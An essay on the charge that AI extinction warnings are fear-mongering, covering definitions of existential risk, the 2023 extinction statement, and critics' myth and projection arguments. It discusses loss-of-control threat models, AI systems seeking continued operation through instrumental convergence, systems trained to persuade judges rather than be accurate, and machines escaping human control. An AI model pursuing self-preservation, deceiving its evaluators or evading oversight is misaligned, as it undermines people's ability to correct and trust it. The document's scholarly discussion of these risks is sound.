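# The charge that concern about AI extinction is fear-mongering, and the replies to it

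## What the charge says and what it is aimed at

A number of computer scientists, philosophers and heads of AI companies warn that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Many critics answer that this is fear-mongering. Some trace the fear to old stories about golems, monsters and robot revolts, some to human anxieties about status and control, and others to an ideology or to the interests of the companies that build the technology. The dispute has gone on since the mid-2010s and intensified in the spring of 2023. The two sides often don't address each other's claims, because the critics are usually talking about the people who give the warnings rather than the future machines they warn about.

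### The claim under attack

The warning is that AI systems may come to exceed human abilities and may pursue goals that people did not intend, and that people may then be unable to stop them. It rests on the observation that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book. If intelligence put humans in charge, something far more intelligent might displace them.

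People who hold this view differ widely in how confident they are. The bleakest version is *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, which predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risk, is much more reserved. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. This would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three. Some regard extinction as plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

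Much of the recent case for concern starts from how companies now build AI. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI would probably end in a loss of control unless developers took specific countermeasures. Anthony Aguirre argued in 2025 that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Both arguments appear in an October 2026 literature review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Many risk researchers also rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

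Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that AI could lead to extinction in more than one way. People might cause it, by accident or on purpose, for instance by using AI to design a pathogen. Or an AI system might pursue goals that clash with human survival. Critics who speak of fear-mongering mostly have this second possibility in mind.

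### Existential risk, superintelligence and misalignment

"Existential risk" covers more than extinction. Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). His fuller treatment, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), applies it to anything that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its chances of a good future. Extinction is one of four classes. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity (roughly, the highest attainable productivity and control over nature), reaches it in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it in good order and later ruins its prospects. Bostrom also does not limit "humanity" to *Homo sapiens*. He would not necessarily count it as a loss if the species changed itself into something else, and a permanent bar on such change could itself be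 an existential catastrophe.

Those values are contestable, which gives the charge of ideology a basis that the word "extinction" alone does not, though the public dispute is mostly about extinction. Émile Torres, now a severe critic of the field, was still writing within it in 2015 and pointed out in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) that people would survive some of Bostrom's "terminal" events. In the same year Bostrom's own group at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), conceded in a technical report that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better phrase because everyone understands it. Swoboda and colleagues make the same choice, having found that writers on both sides use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably.

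Bostrom's 2014 book defines a superintelligence as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is a demanding standard, because those domains include persuasion and planning as well as mathematics. But it concerns only performance and doesn't require consciousness or feeling, so a critic who shows that a chatbot is not sentient has not shown anything about superintelligence.

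Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. The usual example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. Developers may give the system an imperfect proxy for what they want. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but no more accurate. Or the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

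A misplaced coin is a long way from a machine that nobody can stop, and people who disagree about the risk itself largely disagree about that distance. The terms they use are sometimes unclear. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that writers tend to treat misalignment and loss of control as nearly the same thing, although people can lose control in other ways, and that writers often don't explain what being in control would mean.

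### How the worry became public

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing, had warned that people could lose control of machines long before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the extinction scenarios at book length. For some years afterward, executives could still dismiss the concern. In 2016 Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company asked whether people wouldn't notice such a machine and turn it off. By 2023 he too was speaking of an existential risk, though he chiefly meant malicious use.

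The change came after the release of ChatGPT. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but no leading laboratory paused. Early in May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google so he could speak freely. He asked people to imagine something as far beyond human intelligence as human intelligence is beyond a frog's. On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that AI needed regulation.

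Then, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a 22-word statement that called lowering the chance of human extinction through AI "a global priority", and put the danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared that award and led AI research at Meta at the time, did not sign, and neither did Meta's other leaders, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out.

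The sentence contained no mechanism, probability or policy. Altman had faulted the March letter for lacking technical nuance, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that the new text had hardly more, though it dropped the contentious call for a pause. The organisers wanted brevity. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says its purpose was to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. But a warning without an argument leaves readers to wonder about the signatories' motives, and some did so at once. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) went on to ask whether this was a marketing ploy.

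By late 2026, warnings that AI could cause human extinction were common in the news. In September, Brown (2026), *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, explained the warning to American local television viewers, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported a departing Anthropic safety researcher's estimate of the risk over the next ten years. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of self-improving systems. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported his warning alongside Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction and a congresswoman's call for a ban on superintelligence. Head Topics' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of AI Extinction Risk Within Three Years*, a second-hand summary, says Hinton was preparing to take the message to European leaders in Dublin. The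 percentages are personal judgements, and nobody has a method for measuring such a chance.

### Four claims under one word

"Fear-mongering" covers at least four different claims, and writers often make several at once. In the week of the 2023 statement, Norman Lewis attacked "AI fearmongers" in *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, published in the British magazine Spiked. He recalled Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers revolt and humanity dies out, and blamed the present mood on elites who have lost faith in human agency. That autumn, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders discussed a wider range of topics in a New York Times essay, which also appeared as *AI Risks* on Schneier on Security. They began with H. P. Lovecraft's shoggoths, artificial servants that rebelled against their creators, then discussed the philosophy of rich donors and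 the lobbying of large companies.

Each claim is easier to test once readers know whether it is about where the fear comes from, what purpose it serves for the people who hold or spread it, or how it affects everyone else.

According to the claim that the fear comes from myth, people expect AI to turn on its makers because they have heard that story so many times. This is a claim about the fear's origin. The evidence for it is that the scenarios resemble the old tales, and historians of literature and ideas are the best people to judge that resemblance.

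The claim that the fear expresses human self-regard is also about the fear's origin, which it places in psychology. On this view, people attribute their own drive to dominate to machines, or they dread being surpassed. The critics contradict one another about the cause. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang holds, as Schneier and Sanders report, that fears about AI are fears about uncontrolled capitalism. Lewis attributes the fear to too low an opinion of humanity, while others attribute it to too high an opinion. These explanations can hardly all be true of the same people, and neither essay offers much evidence about what the signatories of the 2023 statement feel.

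The charge that the fear serves an ideology is mainly about the fear's function. Schneier and Sanders connect the warnings with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and with longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru name a longer list of ideologies, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. The suspicion is partly based on arithmetic. Bostrom took 10^16 as a conservative figure for the human lives still to come, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Anyone who accepts that calculation has a reason to put extinction ahead of almost everything else, even when the probability is tiny. But concern about extinction does not require that calculation, because someone who cares only about people now alive also has reason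 to want them not to die.

The charge can mean that fear of extinction serves AI companies or that it hides present harms. Schneier and Sanders argue that the regulation Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were requesting would be expensive to comply with and would probably protect the leading firms from start-ups. Gebru and a 2023 editorial in *Nature* argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI already does. The effects of alarm can differ from the intentions behind it. A company may hope to profit from alarm and get strict rules instead, and a sincere warning may unintentionally crowd out other concerns.

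None of the four claims, as stated, implies that there is no risk. Insurers profit from talk of floods, for example, but floods still happen. Schneier and Sanders themselves do not dismiss the "Hollywood nightmare scenarios" out of hand. Critics who think the risk is small or unreal need a further argument about the machines themselves, and some give one. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called the extinction claim "very unlikely and speculative" in 2024, partly because she does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Lewis objected that ChatGPT repeats language without understanding it. His objection does bear on whether the risk is real, but it concerns a chatbot of 2023, and the people he was answering were worried about its successors.

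Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reserve "denialism" for the view that AI poses no danger and "skepticism" for doubt about how much danger it poses. Someone could make all four claims without holding either view. The survey is partisan, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy treat sceptics much as sceptics treat people who worry about AI. They sort objections by the type of "mistaken thinking" involved and promise to reveal the critics' motivations, but later say they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive.

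### A case made mostly in the media

The charge is loose partly because critics have made it informally. Swoboda and colleagues found that opponents of the extinction worry have put their case in opinion pieces, interviews, blogs and social media posts, and that hardly any scholarly publications develop it systematically. They name a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. So they rebuilt three popular arguments as numbered premises: the distraction argument, the argument from human frailty and the checkpoints argument. The argument from human frailty holds that AI becomes an existential danger only through familiar human failings such as recklessness and malice, so it is enough to work against those failings. The checkpoints argument holds that people would have several chances to intervene before a superintelligence could destroy them. Swoboda and colleagues concluded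 that all three arguments raise real considerations but that none gives a compelling reason to discount the risk.

Their remark about the literature is an impression rather than a count, since they describe no systematic search. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They say they are reconstructing a line of thought, not reporting what any particular critic believes, so a critic may fairly reply that he never made the argument they defeated. They also test only part of the charge, because none of the three arguments has a premise about myth or human self-regard, although stories about artificial servants are far older than the companies or movements that critics now blame for the fear.

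## The argument from myth: golems, Frankenstein's creature and robot revolts

Storytellers described artificial servants that endangered their makers centuries before anyone could build a thinking machine. The myth argument is that today's fear of AI comes from these stories. Barthelmess and Furbach (2014) make this argument in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, concluding that robots are no real menace and that the fear of them comes from cultural history and religious tradition.

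A more careful critic would argue mainly that the old stories bias how people judge machines. Several founders of AI research knew the plot well, and it often rests on assumptions that come from human history, such as that a servant will resent serving. People would therefore tend to find a machine takeover plausible whether or not it was likely, and they might not notice this tendency in themselves. This is a serious claim, and it depends on what happens in the stories, which differ more than the phrase "robots turning on their makers" suggests.

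### The golem

The word "golem" occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, and in the Talmud it means something unformed. The Talmudic tale behind the later legends is a few sentences long. In the translation in the Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), a rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no answer. Zeira tells him, "You were created by one of our colleagues. Return to your dust!" The man can't talk, but he does no harm. Just before the tale, Rava remarks that righteous people could create a world if they wished. Just after it, two rabbis study the Book of Creation every Sabbath eve, receive a calf by this means and eat it.

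The Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, an encyclopaedia article by Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, traces the idea through the Middle Ages. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, Jewish mystics in Germany turned the making of a golem into a ritual. They shaped a figure from virgin soil and walked around it while reciting combinations of letters. To undo the work, they walked the other way and recited the letters in reverse. They performed the ritual for the ecstatic experience, and no early source mentions any practical use for the creature. The Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem* similarly describes the practice as a way of coming closer to God.

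The golem became a servant in legends that German Jews began to tell in the fifteenth century. It became dangerous later, in stories about Elijah of Chelm, a Polish rabbi who died in 1583. His golem did the housework and grew larger every day. To stop it, he had to erase the first letter of *emet* ("truth") from its forehead, which left *met* ("dead"). In one version, which the Christian writer Christoph Arnold recorded in a letter of 1674, the golem had grown so tall that the rabbi could no longer reach its forehead, so he ordered it to take off its boots. The golem obeyed and bent down, but when he erased the letter, the clay collapsed on him and crushed him. Jacob Emden, one of Elijah's descendants, wrote down a gentler ending in 1748, in which the rabbi escaped with a scarred face. But Emden also reported that Elijah had feared the golem would destroy the universe.

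The best-known version, about Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, arose more than a century after his death in 1609. According to Scholem's article in the Jewish Virtual Library, the legend was apparently transferred from Elijah to Loew in the second half of the eighteenth century. Humanities' *Golem Revival* (2008) dates the Loew version to the early nineteenth century and notes that neither Loew nor his contemporaries nor his disciples ever mentioned it. The University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits* describes what Gantt Gurley and Edan Dekel have found in more than two decades of tracing the legend's sources. Leopold Weisel's version, published in 1847, became the standard one. In it, a rabbi brings a clay man to life with a slip of paper bearing the name of God, has him chop wood and fetch water, and takes the slip out for the Sabbath. One week he forgets, and the golem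 goes into a frenzy. The golem who defends the Jews of Prague against their persecutors dates from the early twentieth century. Yudel Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, helped to popularise him in 1909 with a book that he passed off as an old manuscript.

Religion alone doesn't explain why the golem became dangerous. Barthelmess and Furbach suggest that it goes wrong because Abrahamic religions forbid people to act like God, as in the story of the Tower of Babel, and that science fiction repeats the pattern. But nobody punishes Rava, and the medieval mystics treated making a golem as an achievement. The dangerous golem appeared only in the early modern period, long after the Bible banned idolatry. Religious disapproval did play some part. In one old legend the golem itself warns against idolatry and asks to die, and Gurley and Dekel read the Prague tale as a warning about a rabbi who oversteps by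 imitating divine creation.

Gurley thinks communities reshape the legend to suit their needs and worries, such as the need for a protector in the early twentieth century. He told the University of Oregon that he expects rapid AI development to produce similar legends. If he is right, people's fears shape the stories at least as much as the reverse, which weakens any argument that the old tale caused the modern worry.

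### Frankenstein, Butler, Čapek and Asimov

The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) becomes violent because people will not accept him, as Barthelmess and Furbach point out, whereas in some famous films the cause is a mistake in his construction. He asks Victor Frankenstein to make him a companion. Victor starts the work and then destroys it, partly because he fears that the pair would have children who would endanger the human species. The novel therefore already contains the idea that one inventor's experiment might threaten humanity, though the harm in the plot comes from neglect and revenge.

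In "Darwin among the Machines", published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, Samuel Butler argued that people were making their own successors as the dominant creatures on Earth. They were constantly making machines more powerful and better able to regulate themselves, and this self-regulation would be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". Over the ages humans would become the inferior race. In this account the machines need not rebel or even dislike anyone, because people bring about their own decline by improving machines for convenience. In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country whose people once destroyed most of their machinery after a scholar persuaded them of this danger. Butler wrote with a good deal of irony, but of all the old texts his is probably the closest to the modern warning.

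Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) depicts a full-scale revolt and introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Čapek's robots are living workers made of artificial flesh. A company sells them as cheap labour, and governments use them as soldiers. At the request of a visitor who pities them, one of the company's scientists makes some of them more like people. They decide they are superior to their masters and kill everyone except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. The play, published three years after the Russian Revolution, is as much about labour as about technology.

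Isaac Asimov was tired of this plot by the 1940s and later called the fear of humanlike machines the "Frankenstein complex". He wrote instead about robots that follow three laws. A robot may not harm a human being, must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. Barthelmess and Furbach object that only a dangerous machine would need such laws, so Asimov conceded the danger he wanted to deny.

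Asimov's stories give the objection some support. He wanted to get rid of the rebellious robot, but in his stories obedient robots often fail because the laws they follow produce something nobody wanted. In "Runaround" (1942), where he stated all three laws, two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch a material they need to survive. The errand is dangerous to the robot, and its strong instinct for self-protection exactly balances the weakly worded order, so it runs in circles around the material.

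### What scholars find in the pattern

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal published the broadest survey of this material in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. In 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, they found four hopes for AI, each with a matching fear. People hope AI will let them live much longer, and fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for a life without work and fear becoming obsolete. They hope machines will satisfy their desires and fear that people will then no longer need one another. They hope AI will give them power over others and fear it will rise up against them. Cave and Dihal argue that control connects each hope to its fear.

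Uprising is therefore one of four recurrent fears, each paired with a hope that has an equally long literary history. A critic who discounts the prediction of an uprising because of its literary history has the same reason to discount predictions of abundance and near-immortality. Some critics do discount both. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is as scornful of the utopian forecasts as of the alarming ones. But technology optimists who use the myth argument only against pessimists are applying it selectively.

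Dihal has also written about how stories of robot revolt draw on the history of slavery, and this gives the critics some of their best material. The ideal artificial servant has a mind good enough to do a person's work but no claim to a person's freedom. Slaveholders wanted the same combination and lived in fear of revolt, and writers who imagine intelligent servants tend to carry over that fear. But enslaved people rebelled because they had lives of their own that their owners were destroying, and a machine might have no such life. Anyone who expects AI to revolt simply because people make it serve them is assuming, without checking, that it would react as enslaved people did. This is a good objection to *R.U.R.* as a forecast, but it doesn't apply to Butler, whose machines never resent anything.

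Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, found that some predictions about AI follow the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which God ends history, makes a perfect world and gives the righteous purified bodies. In the secular version, evolution or technological progress takes God's place, and people upload their minds into machines. Hopeful predictions fit this pattern most closely, since a forecast that ends with AI killing everyone has no righteous survivors and no new world. The comparison fits better when writers contrast extinction with a magnificent future, as Nick Bostrom does when he counts the loss of humanity's potential among existential catastrophes.

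The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the people who talk this way at a transhumanist conference in Britain, where some sixty people discussed using technology to end suffering and death, and on LessWrong, an internet forum founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Her main example from the forum is "Roko's basilisk", which a user called Roko posted in 2010. He argued that a benevolent superintelligence might one day punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. This reminded some users of Pascal's wager, or of the hell they had heard about in Sunday school. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said that the post had caused some readers psychological damage. Yet in a 2016 survey, 84 per cent of the forum members who answered a question about religion held no religious views. Singler infers that religious patterns can shape the thinking of people who have rejected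 religion, although the conference-goers firmly denied this when she suggested it.

Singler makes a good case that the pattern exists, but the basilisk is a poor example of an extinction warning. It is an eccentric thought experiment about a machine that punishes people for the sake of the greater good, and neither the 2023 statement nor the argument from instrumental convergence relies on anything like it. Her evidence about the general public is stronger. When Boston Dynamics released a video of a humanoid robot leaping over obstacles in 2018, people on Twitter replied with jokes and alarm about Skynet, the AI that tries to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films. Their reaction plainly came from the films, since a robot that can jump is no evidence that machines are about to take over.

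Ahmed Tlili, an education researcher, makes the fullest use of monsters. *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Tlili, 2025) matches each thesis of "monster theory", which the literary scholar Jeffrey Jerome Cohen set out in 1996, to a feature of AI. The first thesis is that a monster embodies the anxieties and desires of the culture that made it. Others are that monsters always escape and that they upset established categories. For Tlili, AI "escapes" because it behaves unpredictably and crosses national borders, and it upsets categories because it blurs the line between human and machine intelligence.

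One weakness of the method is that its theses would fit almost any new technology. Tlili uses them to explain both fear of AI and enthusiasm for it, and a theory that explains opposite reactions equally well can't show that one of them is a mistake. Tlili doesn't try to show this. Several of his examples are documented problems, such as facial recognition systems that make more errors with women and people of colour, and he warns that AI might overtake humans if people do nothing but feed it data. He treats the description of AI as a monster as a reason to govern it.

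Several of these writers also appeal to the unease people feel at things that fall between categories. Barthelmess and Furbach cite the "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's name for the sudden drop in people's comfort when a robot looks almost but not quite human. Singler attributes anxiety about AI to "mind out of place", the perception of a mind where nobody expected one. Such unease may well explain why people shudder at a lifelike android, but it does less to explain concern about software that has no face or body.

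### Cultures with other stories

If inherited stories cause the fear, people who grew up with different stories should have less of it. Japan is the usual test case. Barthelmess and Furbach point to Astro Boy, the heroic robot of Japanese comics, whom the foreign ministry named in 2007 as its envoy for safe overseas travel. They offer several explanations for the contrast with the West. Shinto attributes a spiritual essence to everything, including inanimate objects, and has no ban on creating life. Industrialisation after the Second World War improved living conditions for most Japanese people, so they had no equivalent of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. In 1928 the Japanese robot builder Makoto Nishimura described artificial humans as nature's grandchildren.

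The evidence behind the contrast is thin. The one empirical comparison that Barthelmess and Furbach report, a series of experiments by Karl MacDorman with Japanese and American university staff, could not establish any difference. They suggest that the participants were too highly educated to be typical. That may be so, but it leaves them with no measured difference to explain. Even a clear one would be hard to interpret, because Japan differs from Europe in religion, economic history and popular culture all at once. And fondness for a friendly robot is compatible with worry about a superintelligence. (The essay is also careless with facts: it dates *R.U.R.* to 1924 and calls the inventor of the three laws Peter Asimov.)

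Barthelmess and Furbach also compare different periods of Western history. In the *Iliad*, the smith god Hephaestus has golden handmaids who can think and speak and who help him with his work. The sculptor Pygmalion's ivory statue comes to life and has his child. In the eighteenth century, people flocked to see automata that could write, draw or play music, and a supposed chess-playing machine, the Mechanical Turk, toured Europe and America for decades before anyone exposed the trick. Barthelmess and Furbach find no sign in any of these cases that the makers feared their creations.

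This is reasonable evidence that artificial beings do not automatically frighten everyone. But a clockwork figure that writes a fixed text gives nobody a reason to be afraid, and the Turk was a fake. If people were calm about machines that could do very little and grew uneasy as machines became powerful, they were responding to what the machines could do, as a defender of the warnings would expect.

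### From the stories to the warnings

The critics have stronger evidence for their claim that fiction has directly influenced the people who give the warnings. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should therefore expect them to take control in the way described in *Erewhon*. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about a machine that could design ever better machines, and found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed the problem of controlling it. He added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Vernor Vinge, who helped popularise the idea of a technological "singularity", was a computer scientist and a science-fiction novelist.

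The golem legend also appears in the history of computing. Marvin Minsky and Joel Moses, two AI researchers at MIT, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that their families claimed descent from Rabbi Loew. In 1965 Scholem spoke at the Weizmann Institute in Israel at the dedication of a new computer, which he had suggested naming "Golem Aleph". The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* recounts the speech. Scholem joked that the old mystics needed 22 letters to bring their creature to life, while the computer needed only zero and one. He doubted that the golem of Prague could have corrected its mistakes, but said the computer seemed able, in some ways, to learn. He ended with a request to the machine and its maker: "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

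A more recent borrowing is the shoggoth, Lovecraft's rebellious servant. Since late 2022, people in AI have shared a cartoon of one wearing a smiley-face mask. The body represents a language model after training on vast amounts of text, and the mask represents the further training that makes it polite. The cartoon is about how little a friendly surface reveals of what lies behind it, not about rebellion.

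Grba argues that influence of this kind does harm. Science fiction has inspired generations of engineers, and he thinks it makes some ideas seem established whether or not they are sound, and crowds out others. In his view it can supply metaphors and thought experiments, but it is no basis for forecasts, because it is written as drama for a popular audience. He is right about drama. A film needs a conflict and usually an enemy, so films will show hostile machines more often than a gradual loss of influence over institutions that nobody understands any more. Anyone whose picture of AI risk comes from films probably has the wrong picture, including people who dismiss the risk because the films are silly.

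Quoting a story is also different from getting a belief from it. Turing mentioned *Erewhon* only after giving his reasons, which were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. We can't tell from the talk whether Butler gave him the idea and he found the reasons later, or whether he reached the conclusion himself and remembered a novel that illustrated it. The critics' case would be stronger if someone had shown that researchers who read more of this fiction worry more, or that the worry fades in people who learn where the plot came from, but none of the scholars discussed here tested either possibility.

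### Servants that obey too well

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was interested in a danger other than revolt in these stories. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that people should expect disasters like those in fairy tales to happen in the real world wherever they rely on an agency foreign to them to achieve a common purpose. Four years later, in *God and Golem, Inc*, he called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem of Prague.

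Wiener found W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" the most useful story. A couple wish for £200 on a magic paw and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. Wiener's point was that magic is "singularly literal-minded" and grants what people ask for, even if they should have asked for something else. He expected the same of machines that learn. A game-playing machine built to win will win if it can, and will ignore anything the rules leave out. If a government used such a machine to plan a war, the machine would pursue victory as its programmers had defined it, even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless they had included survival in the definition. The machine in this example is misaligned because its goal was badly stated, not because it is hostile.

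Wiener was therefore using folklore to explain a technical problem to readers who knew the tales, a use the myth argument doesn't allow for. His argument doesn't depend on them, because the war-planning example works without any folklore. He also considered human motives, and in the same book described a type of powerful man who is impatient with human unreliability and delighted to find a subordinate that never talks back. Wiener called him a sorcerer and warned that his sorcery would sooner or later injure him too. Critics who say that talk of AI is really about human power could quote that passage with approval.

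People still use the golem in Wiener's way. The Atlanta Jewish Times' *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?* uses a golem without common sense to illustrate the alignment problem, and asks whether people could switch off an AI system as Rabbi Loew switched off his creature. This is partly a modern reading. In the standard Prague version, the golem does its chores well, and the trouble starts when the rabbi forgets to deactivate it. Literal obedience is more central to "The Monkey's Paw" and Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water because the apprentice doesn't know the word that would stop it. The older golem of Chelm is a closer match for loss of control, since it grew until its owner could no longer reach the letter that would stop it. A critic will say the modern scenario comes from such stories, while a risk researcher will say the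 storytellers had noticed a real difficulty with strong servants, and the resemblance fits both explanations equally well.

Allen Newell, who helped write two of the earliest AI programs, drew a more hopeful lesson from fairy tales. He called computing "the technology of enchantment" and hoped that it would put intelligent behaviour into every corner of the world. He thought that Wiener and others had exaggerated the dangers and overstated how rigidly machines make decisions. The second objection could defeat Wiener's argument, because a machine that reliably grasped what people meant, and acted on it, would not behave like the monkey's paw. But grasping what people mean is not enough by itself. The agent that went to the coin's old spot had learned the wrong goal in training, and neither the golem legends nor "The Monkey's Paw" offers much of a model for that fault.

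## The argument from projection: human dominance, status and capital

Some critics trace the fear of AI to old stories. Others say that people who imagine a machine taking over the world are projecting human behavior onto it. Some of these critics point to the drive to dominate that people share with other primates, some to the way privileged groups have treated those they called less intelligent, and some to the conduct of companies.

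These are claims about psychology, so it should be possible to check them. If they are true, worried people attribute this behaviour to machines, and would worry less if they stopped doing so.

### The drive to dominate

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) accuses people who predict AI catastrophes of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means of reaching a goal, and argues that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He attributes the existence of despots and serial killers to brain circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate. Pinker finds it telling that those who predict catastrophe don't imagine an AI that develops "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to rule anyone.

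He extended the argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and adapted the Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots* from it. Jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to carry off cattle. He argued that a mind designed by engineers could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun added evidence from animal behavior in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argue that intelligence and horns both help an animal survive, but that neither creates a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Male orangutans also sometimes fight over females, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude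 that the drive is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

The critics' full argument is that the drive to dominate comes from natural selection, while intelligence is a capacity for reaching goals and includes no goal of its own. AI systems have not had to compete to survive and reproduce, so they will have no such drive unless somebody gives them one. The critics conclude that people who expect a superintelligent machine to seize power must have got the idea from human nature. Only this last step is about projection, and a critic could establish the earlier steps, which are about machines, without mentioning anyone's psychology.

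The elephants support the claim that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate. The claim about natural selection is less secure, because it describes only how people have built AI so far. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that AI able to evolve might become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. If systems copied themselves with variations, and the ones that spread best survived, they would go through the competition that Zador and LeCun say AI has skipped. Today's chatbots might also pick up human habits without evolving, by imitating the human writing they learn from.

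Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* applies the evolutionary argument to what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than people but live at their mercy, and people might likewise live at the mercy of a superintelligence. Its answer is that natural selection produced both gorillas and humans, and will not have produced the AI. But gorillas are in danger largely because people want their forests, and few of those people wish to dominate gorillas. Risk researchers make the same reply to the whole argument, that a machine can be dangerous without a humanlike motive.

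Milton Mueller, who studies internet policy at Georgia Tech, argues that predictions of extinction rest on three fallacies. He set them out in the Internet Governance Project's white paper *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) and returned to the subject in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the Journal of Cyber Policy. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that could match people at most mental tasks. One fallacy is anthropomorphism, in which people attribute humanlike goals, desires and an urge for self-preservation to machines. The other two are the beliefs that a machine could have general intelligence at all and that superior calculation would bring it great power. Mueller needs his objections to these two as well, because a machine without desires could still do great harm if it were generally intelligent and very powerful.

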